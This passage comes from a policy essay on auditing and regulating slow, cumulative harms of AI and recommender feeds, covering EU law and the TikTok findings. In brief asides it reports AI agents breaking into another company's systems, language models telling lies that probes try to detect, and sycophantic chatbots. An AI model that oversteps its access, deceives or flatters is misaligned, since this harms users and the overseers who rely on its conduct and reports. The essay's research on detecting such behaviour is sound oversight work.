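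An auditor could also set a standard for a company's research instead of a limit on harm. Suppose a platform claims that its feed doesn't affect trust in elections. The auditor could check whether the study behind that claim was large enough to detect a loss of half a point. If the platform surveyed only 1,000 people per group when it needed about 40,000, the auditor could reject the claim without deciding how much lost trust would be acceptable.

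### How much does access help?

Critics often call for auditors to have more access to companies' systems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what this access would add. They trained neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's access to a model's internal calculations, its number of queries or transcripts, and its size.

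The value of seeing inside the model depended on the task. When the probes estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, this access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with reasonably large probes. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets could therefore offer more queries instead of more access.

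That trade would fail if the company might cheat. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Probes that used only the model's final answers did no better than chance at detecting this, even with 1,400 queries per model. They did better only when they used the numerical score behind each answer or the model's internal layers.

The final task was to detect lies told by four language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers scored 0.90. Probes with 100 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But when probes with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access may therefore help little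 against harms the auditor did not anticipate.

All these tasks concern how a model behaves when an auditor tests it, and none involves an effect that takes years to build up. Extending the method to slow effects would be difficult because a probe learns from examples with known answers. Goyal and colleagues could train 1,650 small models and measure the bias of each. To train a probe to predict a loss of trust in elections, they would need many platforms whose long-run effect on trust was already known.

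Audits can also be too short to detect slow effects. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Six days may be enough to reconstruct parts of a break-in, but it is far too short to observe a gradual change in users' judgement.

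### What auditors could find in a company's records

The Digital Services Act gives auditors a right to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, and EY reported that Meta cooperated fully. Lack of access therefore does not explain why EY examined so little at Facebook. The Commission's rules do not require auditors to test algorithms unless they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel thinks that research and whistleblowers' evidence about recommender systems should already have raised such doubts.

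An auditor who made full use of this right could learn much more about slow effects on users.

| Company records | What an auditor could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking logs, with the date of each change to the algorithm | How a person's feed changed over time, and which version produced it | How the person would have changed with a different feed |
| Internal experiments, including long holdouts | How a person's own use affects that person over months or years | The effect of everyone else's use |
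| Each user's chatbot conversations, linked over time | Whether harmful conversations are concentrated among a few people | What those people did outside the chatbot |

Ranking logs could help settle the dispute over Facebook's emergency changes in 2020. Internal experiments would be even more useful, because they already have a control group. An auditor could also check whether the company had stopped an experiment early or published only the favourable results. But if the company had never surveyed users about trust or loneliness, the auditor would learn from its experiments only how users' clicks and viewing time had changed.

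Auditors can collect some evidence without relying on the company's account. Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users, such as a 14-year-old, and recording what the algorithm shows them. They cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. Running such accounts for months would reveal gradual changes in a feed. Doing the same with chatbots would reduce trajectory neglect, which occurs when tests check one answer at a time. But simulated users have no friendships or trust to lose, so they can show what people are exposed to but not whether that exposure harms them.

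### What the records leave out

Some evidence doesn't exist in any company's records. If nobody measured trust before a platform launched, auditors can't recover that baseline, however much access they have. Article 34 could prevent the same problem with new features, because it requires services to assess important ones before launch. In the first round of audits, at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to assess features, but they did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

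People who don't use a system are also missing from its records. In the writing-tool example, the company had no accounts for the non-users whose trust fell and no reason to survey them, so even a perfect audit of its internal experiments would miss that change. Outside researchers who obtain platform data under the Act would have the same problem unless they combined it with surveys of the wider public.

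Effects shared by several platforms are hard to detect because each audit covers one service. In the earlier example, three platforms together made teenagers ill. Each platform's auditor would find that the teenagers spent 60 minutes a night on that platform, well below the harmful level of 100. All three audits could be accurate and still miss the harm, because the teenagers' combined time was 180 minutes a night.

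A single audit firm might be able to add up the time teenagers spend on different platforms. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round, though it reported on each one separately. To measure the platforms' combined effect on health, EY would have to identify the same teenagers across platforms and compare their health with that of similar teenagers who spent less time online. The platforms could supply the usage data, but the health data would have to come from surveys, schools or clinics.

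## What can regulators do before the harm is proved?

Taxes, lawsuits and audits all work best once somebody has measured the harm, and by then the system may be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this Collingridge's dilemma.

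Slow effects make the dilemma worse. An ordinary survey would almost certainly miss the damage done in the first year by the news feed in the earlier example. By the time the loss of trust was obvious, much of it could persist for a decade or more after the feed was shut down.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for evidence can also make the evidence harder to gather. For example, ChatGPT launched in most countries on the same day, which left researchers few unexposed places to study. Collingridge advised putting less effort into forecasting a technology's effects and more into keeping it easy to change.

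Lawmakers have mostly turned to risk regulation, which puts duties on a company before anyone has proved an injury. Kaminski explains in *The Developing Law of AI* that this approach seems to suit AI because the harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace, and some lie in the future, which makes them difficult to bring to court. Kaminski also warns that risk regulation has well-known problems. One of them, for slow effects, is that many of the rules still take effect only after something goes wrong.

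### Rules that wait for an incident

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, a company that provides a high-risk AI system in the EU, such as one that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to the authorities. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

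- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" means the harm can reach people who never used the system, and the third outcome could include discrimination that builds up over years. But something must first go wrong with the system. The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples such as misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A feed that works as designed for ten years has none of these problems.

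The 15-day limit also starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company that never asks its users about trust or loneliness has nothing to report, so this kind of rule discourages companies from asking.

Freshfields, another law firm, notes that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also rely partly on incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*.

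The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require an incident, but it excludes most slow effects because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition into three parts. The risk must be significant, for example for public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. And it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

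Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that, under the third part of the definition, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it considerably greater than older ones do. Older chatbots can flatter their users too, so flattery would not count unless newer models made it much more harmful, however many people it affected. A model can also drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even if it does as much harm as before.

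The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which is hard to show for lost trust in elections. The Act's accompanying code of practice lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal as features that contribute to systemic risk. But the four risks it specifies are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Of these, harmful manipulation is the most likely to cover a slow effect.

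Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act does a better job, because it has neither the market requirement nor the link to the most advanced technology.

| Rule | What brings the duty into force | Does it cover a feed that slowly lowers trust in elections? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incidents | An incident or malfunction in a high-risk system | No, because nothing malfunctions and a feed isn't usually a high-risk system |
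| AI Act, systemic risk | A risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models | Only if the feed uses such a model and the model makes the loss considerably greater |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risk | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes |

Incident databases have another weakness, even for sudden harms. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that they count harms but not how often people use the systems. If reported harms double in a year while use triples, reported harms per use have fallen by a third, but the database will show only the doubling. Self-driving cars are the exception because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven, whereas for deepfakes there is no agreed measure of use to divide by.

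### Lawful systems with cumulative effects

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the gap exists throughout the EU's digital law. The rules cover illegal content, defective products and harm to identifiable people. Each of a company's design decisions can comply with these rules, yet together they may change what millions of people know, how they judge information and what they do. When several companies do this, the change is hard to link to any one of them.

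Kommerskollegium's analysis examines gaps in the law and doesn't measure the harm. It is mainly about effects on trade, and Kommerskollegium acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence about them. The agency does not ask for new laws, but it wants the EU to recognise cumulative risks explicitly and to spell out how the Digital Services Act applies to designs that influence behaviour. Seven months later, the European Commission accused TikTok of harming people with videos that were all legal.

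### The findings against TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations might do (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok's assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools, and that parents needed time and skill to set up its controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

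TikTok called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission had still not published the findings in full a month later, so outsiders could not check which side was right.

The November finding was about the "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because they thought the harm came from repetition. They obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about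 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's method of varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). The company can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms the breaches, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

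To confirm its findings against TikTok, the Commission has to show that the company assessed the risk inadequately, or that its safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. It doesn't have to prove that TikTok made any particular person ill, or how much of Europe's teenage depression it caused. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) argues that effective safeguards would reduce how often, and for how long, the feed keeps serving videos that are harmful when watched repeatedly. Investigators can check this with test accounts in days or weeks, rather than waiting years to see what happens to users' mental health.

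TikTok's own risk report helped the Commission's case. In it, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing might harm well-being even when every video followed the rules, and rated a broad group of "online engagement risks" as medium-high, falling to medium after safeguards. Isola points out that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules, although the safeguard against repetition applies to videos that don't break them. TikTok also measured how many people used its safety tools, not whether the tools worked, and did not state how much repetition it would tolerate. This fits a wider pattern that *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) describes, in which companies increasingly set the standards for judging their own AI systems.

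The Commission's approach measures exposure and relies on other research to link exposure to harm. If that link is weaker than the experts believe, TikTok could comply fully and teenagers' health might hardly improve. When an experiment reranked hostile political posts on X, people's sadness changed during the experiment, but the difference was no longer significant afterwards. Months of videos about self-harm might have a much larger effect, but that experiment can't show it. The approach also works only when investigators can recognise the harmful material. They can count videos about extreme dieting, but nobody has a reliable list of the posts that lower trust in elections.

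Such investigations are also slow. Officials spent two and a half years building the tools for them, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken another year or more after the preliminary findings. Dittmer, who draws on research by Amnesty International, blames the law for setting no clear standards in advance and leaving regulators to prove a breach. Dittmer wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would move in this direction by banning platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see. Officials could enforce such a ban faster, but it would do little good if the harm turned out to have another cause.

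### Mechanisms from environmental law

Smuha proposes that the EU adapt three mechanisms from environmental law to deal with AI's societal harms.

The first is an impact assessment that the public can read and comment on before a project goes ahead. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024) makes a similar proposal, arguing that existing laws overlook some kinds of harm or ignore their cumulative effects. A cumulative assessment would add a new system's effects to those of the systems already in use. In the earlier example, where teenagers become ill at 100 minutes of social media a night, it would add the 60 minutes expected on a new platform B to the 60 already spent on platform A.

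This would require data from A, which has no reason to share them with a rival, so a public body would have to collect them. The forecast could also be wrong. If teenagers halved their time on A when B arrived, the total would be only 90 minutes, and blocking B would have prevented no illness.

Smuha's second mechanism is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about pollution, and a similar agency could track trust, loneliness or skills. This might cost less than it seems, because larger losses can be detected with smaller surveys. By the rule of thumb for sample size, each survey would need 40,000 people to detect the feed's half-point loss after one year, and only about 625 to detect the 4-point loss after ten. But the agency would have to run the first survey before the feed launched, and the two surveys would show that trust had fallen but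 not why.

The third mechanism is a set of rights that people can use without showing that anyone has harmed them. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, anyone can request environmental information from public authorities, comment on certain decisions and go to court if the authorities ignore these rights. Similar rights for AI would help people who suspect a harm but can't prove it, or whose own share of the harm is too small to justify a lawsuit. But the rights apply mainly to public decisions, so they would cover a city's plan to buy a facial recognition system but not a company's change to its feed. They can also cause delay. Opponents of wind farms and new housing have used similar rights to hold up projects.

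### Data for independent researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines by applying to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures against them. If the regulator approves the application, it asks the platform for the data. The platform can propose an alternative if disclosure would weaken its security or expose trade secrets.

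Data from companies' internal experiments could be especially useful. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. With data from that experiment, outsiders could check whether the changes reduced repetition and whether the two groups later used the app differently.

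However, researchers can request only data that a platform holds. Article 40 does not let them make a platform run an experiment or survey its users about their mental health. To run their own surveys, they would need money and a way to link people's answers to their platform records without exposing anyone's identity.

### Launching in stages

Regulators could create some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to launch important features in stages. A feature would start in randomly chosen regions, while the others went without it for a fixed period. The company and the regulator would agree in advance on the regions, the outcomes and the dates, and an independent body would survey both groups before the launch. Comparing whole regions would capture much of the effect that people have on one another. Fixing the plan in advance would stop anyone from choosing the comparison with the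 most convenient result. For example, including a few months of protests could have changed the result of the study of Reddit after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison regions would also go without any benefits. Suppose a feature is worth $10 a year to each person, but has a one-in-ten chance of also doing $50 a year of harm that nobody would otherwise trace to it. On average, the feature is worth $5 a year, so holding it back from half the population for two years costs $5 per head across the whole population. If the trial would reveal the harm and lead the company to withdraw the feature, it saves an average of $4 per head in every later year (a tenth of the $40 net loss) and pays for itself 15 months after it ends.

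If the chance of harm is only one in a hundred, the same trial costs $9.50 per head and saves 40 cents a year, so it takes about 24 years to pay for itself. Regulators should therefore reserve staged launches for features they have good reason to suspect of causing harm.

The calculation also assumes that the trial detects the harm. Detecting a half-point loss of trust could require hundreds of towns in each group, and a slow effect might take longer to appear than any company would wait. Staged launches can't help with products that nearly everyone already uses.

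TikTok's control group raises an ethical problem too. It included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can tell from one case whether the withheld changes would have helped. But withholding a protection a company believes in is harder to defend than withholding an untested product. Drug trials often have an independent committee that can stop them early if one group is clearly doing worse, and staged launches could have one too.

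### Independent measurement

Each of these measures would work better if everyone counted harm the same way. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. They wrote in November 2026, while politicians in Washington were debating whether to slow AI development.

Santoro's discussion of health care shows how much an injury rate depends on what is counted in the denominator. Suppose a hospital records 10 injuries in a year in which AI produced 200,000 outputs, contributed to 5,000 clinical decisions and played some part in the care of 1,000 patients. The injury rate is 0.005% per output, 0.2% per decision or 1% per patient. If companies could choose, they would probably report the rate per output. Santoro adds that even a well-defined rate doesn't show that AI caused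 the injuries. Showing that would require comparing the results with those of care without AI.

For slow effects, a standard would also have to specify the outcome, the population and the number of years, and it would need a baseline. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of independent assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. If the standard covered only harms that are easy to count, a company could get a good score while its product made people lonelier.

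### When caution does harm

Mistaken restrictions can also have slow effects that nobody notices. A tutoring chatbot that improves pupils' skills a little each year would have a large effect after ten years. If a regulator blocked it, the pupils would never know what they had missed, and no incident database would record the loss.

Kommerskollegium replies that risk assessments for drugs, food additives and financial products have not stopped innovation. That is true, but the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American drug rules had made patients lose more from missing out on medicines than they gained in safety. Drugs are also easier to test than algorithmic feeds, because treating one person usually has little effect on others.

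Regulators can follow Collingridge's advice and prefer restrictions that are easy to reverse. A platform can switch endless scrolling back on in a day if turning it off does no good, while a company that a ban has driven out of business may never return. Lawmakers can also give a restriction an expiry date and introduce it in some regions first, so that it is tested in the same way as a new feature. The New Mexico ruling could provide such a test if it survives the appeal, since it limits teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram in one state but not in its neighbours.

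A second danger is to free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that the Digital Services Act barely defines risks such as harm to "civic discourse". Platforms might remove lawful posts to be safe, and regulators could stretch the categories to cover whatever was politically sensitive at the time. Vague terms can also help companies. TikTok's first risk report treated the risk to elections mainly as misinformation and did not mention coordinated manipulation of its recommendations, which the Commission later investigated after Romania's presidential election. EFF wants companies and regulators to agree on benchmarks with the help of independent experts.

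The Commission stresses that its November case was not about removing content, but changing the ranking can still affect speech. A feed that spaces out videos about sadness will also bring fewer viewers to someone describing their own depression. The Commission's preferred remedy partly avoids this problem by letting users, rather than officials, choose the topics. TikTok would base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as how long they watch. But users may not always choose what is good for them. In the trial of sycophantic chatbots, slightly more than half of participants preferred the style that lowered satisfaction with human company.

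Finally, companies can game whatever a regulator measures. If a rule banned more than five similar videos in a row, a platform could show five, insert one about football and show five more. Commission officials kept their specific testing methods secret for this reason. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to check the findings and conflicts with Dittmer's demand for clear standards.

Regulators could resolve part of this conflict by publishing the outcome they want and the limit they will enforce, while keeping the test accounts secret and changing them often. An independent survey of the public would be a further check. A platform might learn to recognise test accounts, but predicting which users will answer a survey would be much harder.
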